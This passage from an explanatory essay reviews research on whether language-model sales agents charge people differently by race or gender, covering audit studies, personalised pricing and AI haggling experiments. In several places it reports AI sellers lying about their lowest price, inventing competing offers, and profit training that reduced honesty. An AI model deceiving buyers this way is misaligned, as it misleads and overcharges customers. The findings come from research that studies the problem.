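Doleac and Stein tested a version of this with their iPod advertisements, where buyers might discriminate against sellers and a prejudiced buyer could be outbid. They compared places where an advertisement drew more than two offers on average with places where it drew two or fewer. In the less competitive places, Black sellers got 23% fewer offers relative to white sellers, and their average and best offers fell a further $12 to $13 behind. That fits Becker's claim, but the busier markets tended to be in cities, where people may be more used to dealing with other races,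 and the study could not separate the two explanations.

Becker's argument works less well against statistical discrimination, because a seller who guesses correctly makes money from it. Competitors would have to undercut the high prices to stop this, but car buyers have little way of knowing what other people paid. A dealer could advertise one low price for everybody, but in the two-group example, switching to a flat $600 means giving up $27,000. The dealer would have to sell 45 more cars, on top of the existing 130, to earn it back. Ayres and Siegelman make a similar point about real dealerships, some of which may get up to half their profit from a tenth of their sales. A few dealers were still trying posted prices by 1992. Ayres and Siegelman see their results as a direct challenge to the idea that discrimination cannot last in a competitive market.

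More recently, Sagl (2024), in *Dispersion, Discrimination, and the Price of Your Pickup*, matched Texas pickup truck sales from 2011 to 2019 with data on the buyers. Repeat buyers tended to pay consistently high or consistently low prices. Differences in how dealers treated buyers accounted for about 25% of the price variation that remained after adjusting for the truck itself, but demographics, including income, explained only 0.5% of it.

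Sagl then built a model of the market to simulate other ways of pricing. Dealers earned around 19% more than with uniform prices when they used everything they could learn about each buyer, but 0.3% less when they used only demographics. Competition did not eliminate the gains from personalised pricing, because dealers mostly agreed on which buyers cared least about price and had little reason to compete for them with discounts.

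So a profit-seeking dealer who has spent an afternoon with a customer may gain very little from knowing the customer's race or gender. Both are likely to matter more at the start, when the dealer knows almost nothing else. In Chicago, much of the gap appeared in the first offer, a few minutes into the visit.

### What personalised prices earned

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, applied the pricing rule at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company. Its customers were small businesses looking for staff, so the results are not direct evidence about race or gender. But they show what a firm can gain by measuring how buyers respond to prices instead of guessing.

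In August and September 2015, ZipRecruiter showed 7,867 businesses a monthly price chosen at random from ten options between $19 and $399. Its usual price was $99. Each business had already filled in a form about itself and the job, including its location and whether it offered medical insurance. Dubé and Misra turned the answers into 133 variables, used them to estimate how likely each business was to buy at any price, and then calculated the most profitable price for each one. Serving an extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so profit was practically the same as revenue.

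Most of the predicted gain came from raising the $99 price, which was far too low. The model predicted that the best single price, $327, would earn 55% more per prospective customer than $99. Personalised prices would earn another 19% on top of that. They ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277.

A second experiment that autumn tested the prices on new businesses. ZipRecruiter's managers capped the personalised prices at $499 and chose $249 as the uniform price. The company earned $22.57 per prospective customer at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalised prices. The 10% gain from personalised prices over the $249 price was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069).

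Most businesses would pay less under personalised pricing. Without the cap, 63% of the personalised prices were below $327, and the businesses offered them tended to be smaller and to provide fewer employee benefits. The rest would pay so much more that customers' total surplus would fall by 25%, and customers would lose more than ZipRecruiter would gain. With the $499 cap, total customer surplus would fall by only about 2%. When Dubé and Misra used welfare measures that give more weight to customers who get little surplus, customers as a whole were better off with personalised prices, even without the cap.

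Pricing by group can also help the group, unlike in the two-group example. Dubé and Misra imagine six customers who value a service at $1, $2 and so on up to $6. The best single price is $4, and only three of them buy. If the seller can recognise the $2 and $3 customers by a shared trait, which could be race or gender, and can also pick out the $1 customer, it charges the pair $2 each and the $1 customer $1. Everyone else still pays $4. All six buy, profit rises from $12 to $17, and nobody pays more than before.

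For the same reason, limiting the information a seller may use does not always protect buyers. Dubé and Misra simulated rules barring ZipRecruiter from using certain kinds of information to set prices, and in several cases customers as a whole were worse off than when the company could use all its information.

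## Do language models offer different prices or deals to people of different race and gender?

ZipRecruiter showed random prices to thousands of businesses before it could estimate what each would pay. A newly released language model has no data from such an experiment, only whatever its training text contained about people and prices. Researchers usually test for race and gender differences by asking a model for a single number, then changing the name in the question and asking again. A few have gone further and had two models haggle.

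### A bicycle from Lakisha or from Logan

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025), first released in 2024, is the best-known test of this kind. The researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for advice about a named person. In some questions, the user wanted to buy a bicycle, a car or a house from that person and asked how much to offer first. Others were about a job candidate's salary, an election, a chess match or a sports ranking. The researchers wrote 42 question templates, put 40 names into each and asked every version 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers.

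They used names because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a question stated someone's race. Half of the first names, such as Lakisha and Jamal, were ones that Americans in a survey had mostly associated with Black people, and these came with the surname Washington. The other half, such as Claire and Logan, were associated with white people and came with the surname Becker.

Each purchase question had three versions. The shortest mentioned only "a bicycle" or "a car". A longer one described the item, and the longest added a reference price, such as the car's value in the Kelley Blue Book, a US price guide. GPT-4's average suggested first offers were as follows.

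| What the question mentioned | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bicycle | $61 | $86 | $81 | $226 |
| A 2021 Trek bicycle | $336 | $340 | $332 | $351 |
| The same Trek, with a $500 reference price | $393 | $394 | $394 | $396 |
| A car | $16,444 | $16,375 | $18,270 | $19,165 |
| A 2015 Honda Accord | $8,202 | $8,149 | $7,990 | $8,408 |
| The same Honda, with a $15,000 reference price | $12,372 | $12,258 | $12,447 | $12,475 |

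When the prompt gave no details, GPT-4 suggested an average of $154 for a white seller's bicycle and $74 for a Black seller's. Julian Nyarko, one of the researchers, rounded these to $150 and $75 in Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024). Almost all of the gap comes from the high prices suggested for white men. White women's average was $81, slightly below Black men's $86. For cars, the gap was smaller relative to the price, about 12%, and depended much more on race than on gender.

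The named person here is the seller, so a low number is bad for them. The test is therefore more like Doleac and Stein's iPod experiment, in which buyers offered less to sellers with dark-skinned hands, than the Chicago audits. Nyarko's explanation to Stanford HAI was that the training text probably includes sales like these. If Black sellers tend to get less for a car on a site like Craigslist, a model that predicts likely text will, without anything like intent, produce a lower number after a Black-sounding name.

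But "a bicycle" could be almost any bicycle, so the suggested offer depends on both a guess about what the seller owns and a judgment about how hard to bargain. A low offer to Lakisha Washington may just mean that GPT-4 associated her name with a cheaper bicycle. The gap between Black and white sellers fell from $80 to $4 once the question specified the Trek, so most of the gap probably came from different assumptions about the bicycle.

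Houses were an exception. GPT-4 showed no clear racial gap when the question said only "a house". But when the question described a three-bedroom house in Austin, without giving a price, GPT-4 suggested about $276,000 to Black sellers and $303,000 to white ones. Some of its answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. More detail about an item doesn't always help, because it can give the model a new basis for stereotyping.

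Including a reference price in the question worked better. Salinas and colleagues describe the resulting answers as virtually identical, which was true for the bicycle and the house. For the Honda, GPT-4 still suggested $146 less to Black sellers, a gap of about 1% that is too large to be chance given the number of answers. Oddly, the gap was only $24 when the question described the car without giving its value.

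The researchers repeated the test on five other models and got broadly similar results. One was GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4. When the prompt gave no details, GPT-4o's racial gap was $31 for a bicycle, compared with $80 for GPT-4, and $2,271 for a car, almost the same as GPT-4's $2,308. When the prompt included reference prices, GPT-4o suggested offering Black sellers $3 more for the bicycle and $63 less for the car.

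### What a reference price leaves open

A dealership's seller agent would have the car's details and list price, and GPT-4's answers were nearly equal when it had that kind of information. GPT-4 seems to have taken a roughly fixed percentage off the reference price, about 21% for the bicycle and 10% for the house, whatever the seller's name. This is mildly reassuring, because the name could also have changed GPT-4's guess about how low the seller would go.

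This reassurance is limited, though. A rule of thumb is enough to make one opening offer to a stranger, but a profit-seeking agent has to decide how far to lower its price for a particular buyer, and no price guide lists the most that buyer will pay. Even if the agent were certain of the car's value, it could fall back on associations with the buyer's name to guess that limit.

It is also hard to predict whether those associations would raise or lower the price. A model might quote Black buyers less if it associates Black-sounding names with having less money, or more, as dealers did in Chicago, if it associates them with not knowing that car prices are negotiable. Human sellers don't all favor the same groups either. Taxi drivers in Lima quoted higher fares to men than to women. So a low offer to a Black seller in one of these tests doesn't imply a high price for a Black buyer.

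### Salary advice from newer models

Researchers have tested more recent models on salary negotiation, which is structured like a car sale, with the worker as the seller and the employer as the buyer.

Early results were mixed. When Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 what to offer a software developer, it suggested $1,340 more for Black candidates than for white ones, but the gap disappeared when the question gave the candidate's years of experience. For a lawyer with three years of experience, it suggested $5,235 less for women than for men, but $605 more when the question added a previous salary of $128,000. Salinas and colleagues also cite studies by Gaebler and colleagues on hiring, and by Tamkin and colleagues on a range of other decisions, in which models favoured minorities.

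Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT. The prompts asked for an opening salary offer, varying the employee's gender, university and major, and whether the employee or the employer was asking. The employee's gender made a statistically significant difference to the suggested salary in all four versions. But with that many prompts even a trivial difference could be significant, so the relative sizes of the effects are more informative. Gender affected the salary less than university or major did, and the biggest gaps were between versions of ChatGPT and between the two sides of the negotiation.

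In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) tested what opening salary five language models, including GPT-4o Mini and versions of Claude and Llama, would suggest to a user before a job interview in Denver. They varied who the user was and covered junior and senior jobs in five fields, including law and engineering. The suggested salaries were lower for women than for men, according to FlowingData's *salary negotiation bias from chatbots* (2025).

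*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, reporting two studies with 86,000 queries in total. The first used 6,000 open-ended requests for advice, modelled on what professionals had asked a negotiation-coaching tool. The candidates stated their gender, were 35 or 45 years old and worked in one of three occupations. Men got higher salary recommendations, by an average of $2,408, in all six combinations of age and occupation.

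In the second study, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models, and all four recommended higher targets for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The average gap across all four models was $5,820, but this figure depends heavily on Claude. Each model answered the same number of queries, so the other three must have averaged only about $2,450. Born and colleagues put more weight on the gap's consistent direction than on its average size. The direction is hard to dismiss because the candidates had the same qualifications and the pattern held for models from four companies.

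The models also recommended wider salary ranges for men. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. The researchers interpreted this as giving men more room to negotiate, although part of the difference may come from men's higher salaries.

Born and colleagues also asked the models to rank 25 things a candidate could negotiate, from stock options to parental leave. The models ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and stock options, relocation help and pay rises higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant gender difference. The researchers then had 500 American adults rate how strongly they associated each item with breadwinners or caregivers. The more people associated an item with caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women (an absolute correlation of 0.71).

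One possible defence is that the models were predicting what people want, since women may on average value flexibility more and men may value pay more. The researchers reply that the candidates had expressed no preferences and mentioned no children. Applying a group average to someone like that is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. The defence is also weaker for the salary target than for parental leave, because someone who would like to work from home has no obvious reason to ask for less money.

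Born and colleagues tested only the advice that models give, not whether anyone follows it or ends up with a lower salary. There is reason to expect some effect, because a candidate with a lower target may open lower, and sellers who asked for more did earn more in Anthropic's Project Deal. An agent negotiating a salary by itself might also choose the target, so a woman could lose money without reading the advice. But the employer's agent has its own limit, and a $15,915 difference in targets could shrink a lot by the time the two sides agree.

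The study used only names people associate with white people, so it provides no evidence about race. It also can't identify the cause, which could be the training text, the later training that makes models helpful, or hidden instructions.

### A test that found no gender gap

Khern-am-nuai (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to recommend hourly rates for 60,000 freelancers from an online platform. Clients see a freelancer's rate, so this task is closer to setting a price than most salary questions are. The 480,000 recommendations showed no evidence of gender discrimination.

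The models' recommended rates for freelancers differed by 19.5% to 130.4% depending on geography, and the premium for age reached 46%. The average recommendation ranged from $30.72 to $45.77 per hour depending on the model, higher than the $23.60 the freelancers themselves charged on average.

One possible reason gender mattered in the salary questions but not here is the amount of other information the model had. A model given a freelancer's whole profile may rely little on gender, while the salary tests described candidates with little more than a name, an age and a job title. This is only a guess, because the two kinds of test also differed in the models used and the numbers requested.

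The absence of a gender gap doesn't rule out a disparate impact by ethnicity, since the gaps by geography were so large.

### When two models haggle

A negotiation gives a model many chances to treat someone differently. The model can open with a higher price, concede more slowly, or end the talks. A test that collects only single answers can capture at most the first of these.

Negotiation benchmarks mostly don't help answer this question, because their designers try to keep identity out of them. For instance, *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) removed every mention of gender and told the models that they were representatives of the negotiating parties. This is sensible for comparing models' bargaining skill, but such a benchmark can't detect whether offers differ by race or gender.

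Khaki and Choi (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo play both the buyer and the seller in a simple sale, using eight identities (white, Black, Asian and Latino men and women). They compared games in which one side knew the other's race and gender with games in which neither did. Sellers made more profit when they knew the buyer's identity, and buyers also did better when they knew the seller's.

The dollar figures deserve some caution because they come from OwnYourAI's *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems*, an AI consultancy's summary of the paper. Sellers made $1.03 more from Latino buyers than from white buyers. In the identity-blind games, sellers opened at $48.50 on average and made a profit of $5.85, so the difference is about 2% of the opening price but about 18% of the profit. For comparison, Chicago dealers' profit on their final offers was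 73% higher for Black women than for white men.

OwnYourAI reports that sellers made higher opening offers to women and to Latino buyers. The buyers' own bargaining can't explain that difference, just as it couldn't explain the difference in first offers in Chicago.

The later stages are harder to interpret. Unlike the Chicago testers, a language model playing a Latino buyer has no script, and if its instructions mention the identity, it may bargain according to a stereotype of Latino buyers. A gap in the final price could then come from either the buyer model or the seller model. The cleanest design would tell only the seller the buyer's identity and have the buyer send the same messages under every identity.

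Khaki and Choi also tried to help the buyers by changing their instructions. One prompt told the buyer to act desperate and beg for a lower price. According to OwnYourAI, this made the negotiations 23% longer and increased the buyers' profit by $6.13 to $6.65, about six times the gap between Latino and white buyers. But disparities remained. If a prompt helps every buyer by the same amount, it narrows the gap between groups only when the disadvantaged buyers use it and the others don't.

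The success of begging is also a reason to be careful about applying these results to people, because a human customer who seemed desperate for a car might well pay more.

### Would any other detail have had the same effect?

Strangely, each side gained on average when it knew the other's identity. If GPT-4 Turbo were consistently prejudiced against some group, members of that group should do worse and others should do better. Prejudice alone doesn't explain why the informed side would gain on average.

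In a simulation, the researchers usually set the limits themselves, and a Latino buyer's limit is then the same as a white buyer's. Race and gender would not help the informed player guess the other's limit, so such guessing is unlikely to explain the result.

Language models also have trouble profiting from useful information. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents accurate information about what the other side wanted. The agents considered it early in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better deals. Opening offers influenced the final agreements much more than this information did.

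*PrefBench* (2026) tests a situation even closer to a car dealer's. A language model sells vehicle extras to simulated buyers and sees a description of each buyer, but not what the buyer would pay. In 7,500 negotiations, the models closed more than 99% of their deals, yet the best of them earned only slightly more than a seller that set prices at random. A simple rule for making concessions earned far more. The models evidently set their prices too low, even with the buyer descriptions. If that is typical, a model without special training is unlikely to work out from someone's race how much they will pay and then charge them that amount.

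A more mundane explanation for the gains is that adding any fact about the other player changes how GPT-4 Turbo bargains. OwnYourAI reports that the buyer's counteroffer was closely related to the final price in the blind games but had little to do with it in the informed games, because of a fixed $50 offer. The extra information may have made the players stick to round numbers. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found similar behavior in newer models, which tended to propose the same generic prices even when their private valuations differed.

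Telling the seller something irrelevant about the buyer, such as that they were born in March or are left-handed, would help to decide between these explanations. If the seller's profit rose by as much as it did after learning the buyer's race and gender, the gain would have nothing to do with race or gender. Comparing informed and blind games can't rule this out, because the informed player gets both an identity and an extra piece of text.

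The $1.03 gap between Latino and white buyers is better evidence, because the seller has the same kind of information about both. It still needs to be compared with the gaps that arise by chance. Prices for left-handed and right-handed buyers, for example, might also differ by 50 cents. Four racial groups make six possible pairs, and the largest of six gaps will usually look large even if all of them are due to chance. OwnYourAI gives no margin of error for the $1.03, so the gap is weak evidence that GPT-4 Turbo charges Latino buyers more, and weaker still for any model in use in late 2026.

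Other labels can change prices much more. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), researchers gave models personalities in a similar buying and selling game and ran about 250 games for each. Sellers labeled "altruistic" got $43.63 on average, and those labeled "competitive" got $55.96. The $12 difference is not surprising, because those words are practically instructions about how to bargain. But it means that if a model associated women with cooperation, for example, the association would not have to be very strong to change the price by a dollar.

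### Language, dialect and appearance

Customers rarely tell a seller their race, so an agent is more likely to infer it from their name, photograph or writing style.

The language of a negotiation can considerably change how often AI agents reach a deal. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over 12 second-hand items in English and in Korean. The items, dollar prices and each side's private target were the same in both languages. The agents reached a deal in 77% of the Korean negotiations and 53% of the English ones.

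Average prices also differed, at 0.51 in English and 0.26 in Korean on a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's. If the targets for a car were $20,000 and $22,000, that would be about $21,000 in English and $20,500 in Korean. The buyers' opening offers were almost the same, and the difference appeared later, as Korean-speaking sellers conceded more. An audit of opening offers alone would have missed it.

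The $500 difference can't be read as a discount for Korean speakers, because the average prices cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, and many more of the Korean ones did. Both agents also switched languages together, as did their instructions about how tough to be, which may sound milder in Korean. When Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash, the difference in how often the agents reached a deal was about half as large and only just distinguishable from zero.

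Some languages make less difference. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared English with Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi in a buying and selling game. Sellers kept an average of 7.12 out of a surplus of 20 in English, and slightly more in the other languages.

Dialect may be a more worrying signal than language, because customers can reveal it unintentionally and the company may not notice. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a test of ten models on sentences with the same meaning in different kinds of English. The models associated African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives relevant to housing than they did Standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than American English in some contexts, so the models were not simply penalizing people for seeming Nigerian.

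This test measured the adjectives models link with each dialect, not the prices they quote, and a model that links a dialect with an unflattering word might still quote everyone the same rent. But it does show that models respond to dialect even when nobody states a race. The same sentences could easily be used to test prices, by having a buyer make identical offers in each dialect and comparing the seller's replies.

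The person who instructs an agent can also affect the result. Ellmo, an AI vendor, describes a study in which women's agents did better than men's when selling, the reverse of the usual gap between human sellers. Ellmo attributes this to people's written instructions, which carry their own assumptions about bargaining into the negotiation. A vendor's summary is weak evidence, but the result is a reason not to assume that agents will always reproduce the human pattern. The study also concerns how well agents bargain for the women and men who instruct them, which is a separate issue from whether a seller charges women more.

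Appearance could matter when an agent sees a profile picture. *Kiss up, Kick down* (2024) assigned GPT-4o and other models, and their opponents, images that looked more or less aggressive. GPT-4o tended to accept lower offers from aggressive-looking opponents and may have bargained harder with weaker-looking ones. The experiment tested aggressiveness, not race or gender, but stereotypes link them. A model that stereotyped women as less aggressive might bargain harder with them. If it also applied the common stereotype of Black men as aggressive, it would give Black men better deals, whereas the dealers in the larger Chicago study gave them the worst.

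## Does optimising for profit make agents price by person?

The models in those tests had learned from text and from general training to be helpful, and nobody had rewarded them for getting a high price. A company that rewards its agent for high prices gives it an incentive to work out which customers will pay more. Whether the agent would use race or gender to do this depends on how well agents can tell buyers apart and on what they learn from training for profit.

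### How the best haggler treated different buyers

OpenAI's o3 was the most successful of the five 2025 models in the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran. Each model haggled over the same 600 products, as both buyer and seller, against every other model and a copy of itself. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55% of its remaining margin per round, the fastest rate of any seller. It kept 77% of the surplus and closed 95.6% of the possible deals.

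As the seller, o3 kept 88.4% of the surplus when the buyer was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% when the buyer was a copy of itself. At those shares, Gemini would pay $21,768 for the car with $2,000 of surplus and the o3 buyer would pay $21,354, although both had the same limit. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as first-degree price discrimination, which means charging each customer the most that customer will pay.

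That interpretation is only partly right. A seller that had found each buyer's limit would have taken nearly all the surplus from both. Instead, o3 separated buyers that pushed back from buyers that didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up about two thirds of its remaining room in each round and settled early. Liang and Xu found a milder form of the same effect. An unchanged GPT-5.2 seller left 37.9% of the surplus to a GPT-5.2 buyer, but 35.2% to the weaker GPT-5 mini.

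A seller that responds to resistance can charge groups different prices without knowing anyone's race or gender. For example, if women pushed back less than men on average, they would pay more, even with their names removed. The Chicago audits deliberately excluded differences in pushback by giving every tester the same script.

The tournament is weaker evidence for a winning strategy than its 15,000 negotiations might suggest, because only five models took part and only o3 opened so high. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at about twice its cost, conceded slowly and still kept 72.6% of the surplus as a seller. All five models' instructions also recommended opening aggressively and pacing concessions, so o3 didn't have to discover the approach itself.

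### Two stages of training

Bergemann and colleagues then tried to teach haggling to two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They did it as follows:

1. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiated against itself in the simulator, and the researchers filtered the transcripts.
2. They cut each negotiation into turns and trained Qwen3 to reproduce each turn, given everything that had come before it.
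3. The imitating model then haggled with GPT-4.1, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller. It tried each situation eight times, with the same product and the same limits.
4. A program scored the eight attempts. Training made the moves in above-average attempts more likely and the moves in below-average attempts less likely.

Imitation made Qwen3 a tougher seller. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B version's share of the surplus rose from 32.5% to 60.6%. But the share of possible deals that the 14B seller closed fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. The 8B buyer was an exception, because it had been so weak that imitation got it both better prices and more deals. Reinforcement learning, in steps 3 and 4, brought the 14B seller back to closing 99% of possible deals. It kept 40.2% of the surplus, almost the same as before any training.

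The scoring explains much of this. An attempt could earn up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers, and up to one more point for the agent's share of the surplus, which was zero if there was no deal. In the car example, selling at $21,500 would earn 0.75 points for the share, and selling at $20,500 would earn 0.25. If holding out for the higher price risks losing the buyer, it raises the expected score only when it works more than a third of the time.

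The 14B seller did better after giving up the tougher style. After imitation, sellers kept between 51% and 68% of the surplus in the deals they closed, depending on the product and the opponent. But they lost half the deals, so they captured at most about a third of the available surplus. After reinforcement learning, that share was about 40%, only slightly above the 38% captured before any training.

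The scoring had another flaw, which Bergemann and colleagues also point out. When no profitable deal existed, the seller earned zero for surplus whether it walked away or sold at a loss. After imitation training, the 8B seller had almost stopped selling at a loss. After reinforcement learning, it did so in 4% of these cases against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini, which it had never trained against.

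Training only against GPT-4.1 also gave Qwen3 little incentive to distinguish between buyers. The buyers had different price limits, but they all bargained the same way and none had a name.

### A share of the surplus is not a profit

Rewarding an agent for its share of the surplus instead of its profit in dollars could change who pays more. A $200 markup earns a perfect score if the buyer would accept no more than that, and so does a $1,500 markup for a buyer whose limit is $1,500, though a dealer would much prefer the second sale.

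In the earlier two-group example, a dealer maximising dollar profit charges group A a $600 markup and group B $1,500. An agent trained to maximise its share of the surplus would still charge group A $600 but would charge group B only $200, so group B would pay less than group A instead of more. It would choose $200 because that is the most that 70 of group B's 100 buyers will pay, and each sale to them at that markup would count as perfect.

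Switching the reward to dollars might not fix this. The training method, GRPO, takes each of the eight attempts' scores, subtracts their average and divides by how much they vary. Since all eight attempts involve the same buyer's limit, the division largely cancels out the difference between high-stakes and low-stakes sales. A company could therefore believe it was training an agent to maximise profit when the training was giving low-stakes sales nearly as much weight as high-stakes ones.

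### Choosing whom to sell to

Training has produced stronger results when the seller can choose among several buyers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, the profit-trained seller has one product and a limited number of messages to divide between buyers who can't see each other's conversations. It consistently closed deals with high-budget buyers. Models without this training tended to focus on whoever bid highest early on and didn't check whether another buyer could pay more.

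*Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended this to sellers with several similar products, where each buyer wants at most one. The reward counted only the total surplus the seller captured, but the seller still learned to match products to the buyers who valued them most. It equalled or beat far larger models that hadn't had this training.

These are the clearest demonstrations that an agent can learn to work out who will pay most just by optimising for profit. They don't show it charging two people different prices for the same thing. The likely harm is also different, because a seller limited to a few messages can stop answering people who seem to have less money. If those people more often belonged to one group, its members would lose the chance to buy more often, and comparing the prices people paid wouldn't reveal this.

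### Knowing the buyer without profiting from it

Without special training, models have been much worse at using information about a buyer to make more money. *PrefBench* is a useful test of this because its simulator generates each buyer's hidden traits, including how much they would pay, partly from a profile that the seller sees. The profile gives the buyer's age band, income band, household stage, car ownership and intended use of the car.

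The three main models hardly haggled. DeepSeek V4 Flash ended 7,408 of its 7,500 negotiations in the first round, and the other two did so even more often. DeepSeek's average profit was $6,749, compared with $6,572 for a seller that acted at random. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus earned less than the random seller. A simple rule opened at 2.2 times the list price of the extras and came down towards 1.1 times. It lost more than a quarter of its sales but still earned $14,774. More detailed instructions made DeepSeek V4 Flash close slightly more deals but earn about $2,600 less per negotiation.

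Low profits don't prove that the models treated everyone alike, because a seller can price too low for everybody and still quote older or richer buyers higher prices. *PrefBench* doesn't report prices by type of buyer, and it leaves fairness between groups to future work.

Cosentino and colleagues, at Salesforce, examined where the process fails by having agents negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some runs, the seller received a ranked list of what the buyer cared about. The seller's private reasoning showed that it understood the list, but its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 0 is the worst deal it would accept and 1 is ideal. The buyer's score rose from 0.650 to 0.719. With 100 negotiations in each condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller.

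The sellers used the list to please the buyer, moving their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted without asking for much in return. When the researchers made agents write down before each offer what they would give and what they wanted back, the deals were no more efficient, and informed agents failed to agree more often. However, a seller might find a buyer's limit easier to exploit than their priorities.

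Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested this in *Used Car Salesbots?*. Despite the title, the goods were ten groceries worth a few dollars each, such as rice and bananas. Each agent haggled with a copy of itself, and the researchers varied who knew the other side's price limit. The table gives the seller's average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model playing both sides | Only the seller knows the other's limit | Neither knows | Only the buyer knows the other's limit |
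|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 60% | 64% |

All five models sold for less when they knew exactly how much the buyer would pay, the opposite of what economic theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the uninformed side made an ambitious opening offer and the informed side conceded towards it. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, a seller that didn't know the buyer's limit of $2.64 opened at $3.20, reasoning that it should start near the top of the likely range. A seller that knew the limit might have seen no point in asking for more than that.

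If the same thing happens when an agent guesses from a buyer's name, it could correctly guess that the buyer will pay a lot and still end up charging them less than if it had made no guess. So an agent with a stereotype about who will pay more wouldn't necessarily profit from it.

Human car salespeople find a buyer's price limit by asking questions. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), active listening and empathetic questions made up 30% of the strategies people used, but less than 5% of those any model used. The study's older OpenAI models mostly favoured one side whatever the situation, and some invented competing offers.

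This weakness may not last. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, an AI merchant deals with the same 24 customers for dozens of rounds and can write down what it believes about each one. GPT-5.4 earned $266 with reasoning off and $1,936 with reasoning set to high. The best model in the study still earned less than a third of what a merchant with perfect information could have. A short run of *PrefBench* with reasoning on showed no such improvement, so extra reasoning may help more when an agent can learn from repeated dealings with the same person.

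### Training for profit made sellers ask for more and lie more

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to sell, using two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO. During training, the seller always knew the buyer's limit, and its reward was its share of the surplus. The buyer was an untrained copy of the same model. The researchers then tested the trained seller in all four information conditions. Changes are in percentage points of the surplus, and a lost sale counts as zero earnings for the seller.

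| Who knew the other side's limit | Price change, GRPO | Seller's earnings, GRPO | Price change, CISPO | Seller's earnings, CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +37 | +37 | +48 | +30 |
| Only the seller | +35 | +31 | +47 | +18 |
| Only the buyer | +33 | −6 | +43 | −4 |
| Neither | +48 | −10 | +49 | −28 |

Prices rose by similar amounts after training whether or not the seller had access to the buyer's limit, the most the buyer would pay. Training seems mainly to have made the seller ask everyone for more. It earned more when it had the limit, but without it, the higher prices lost so many sales that it earned less than before training. Having the limit must have helped the seller avoid some of those losses, but there is little sign here that it tailored prices to individual buyers.

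The CISPO seller bargained so aggressively that, in the condition it was trained in, its average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average by agreeing. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell by 28 percentage points. A human customer would be less likely to accept a price above their limit, so training against a weak simulated buyer may reward tactics that fail with people.

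Another model, GPT-5.2, rated the sellers' honesty about their lowest price from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). In the training condition, the rating dropped by 0.44 points with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO, though nobody had rewarded lying. Untrained models weren't very honest either. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 told a buyer it couldn't sell the bread below $2.30 when its lowest price was $1.32.

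An agent that told everyone the same lie could still end up charging people different prices. False claims about cost work best on people who don't know the real cost. In the Consumer Federation of America survey, Black respondents were about twice as likely as white respondents to think a car's sticker price was fixed. An agent that told every customer "this is the lowest we can go" could therefore get more money from Black customers without knowing their race.

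The change was easier to see in the prices than in the wording. In one example, a version of the model trained as both buyer and seller wrote almost the same polite messages about a bag of salt as the untrained model. But it asked for $7.00 instead of $5.50, and the deal closed at $6.50, above the buyer's limit of $6.17.

### The missing experiment

No study appears to have trained a seller agent to maximise profit and then varied the buyers' race or gender. Research on race and gender mostly uses models without this training, and research on profit mostly doesn't specify the buyers' identity.

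Some benchmarks leave out identity on purpose. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* leaves out gender, and *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* gives its customers and merchants abstract labels so that the agent can't rely on stereotypes.

Suitable simulators already exist, so the missing experiment would mostly require giving the buyers names and controlling how their limits relate to those names. Researchers would train separate copies of one model in several simulated markets:

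- **No relation.** Buyers in every group draw their limits from the same distribution.
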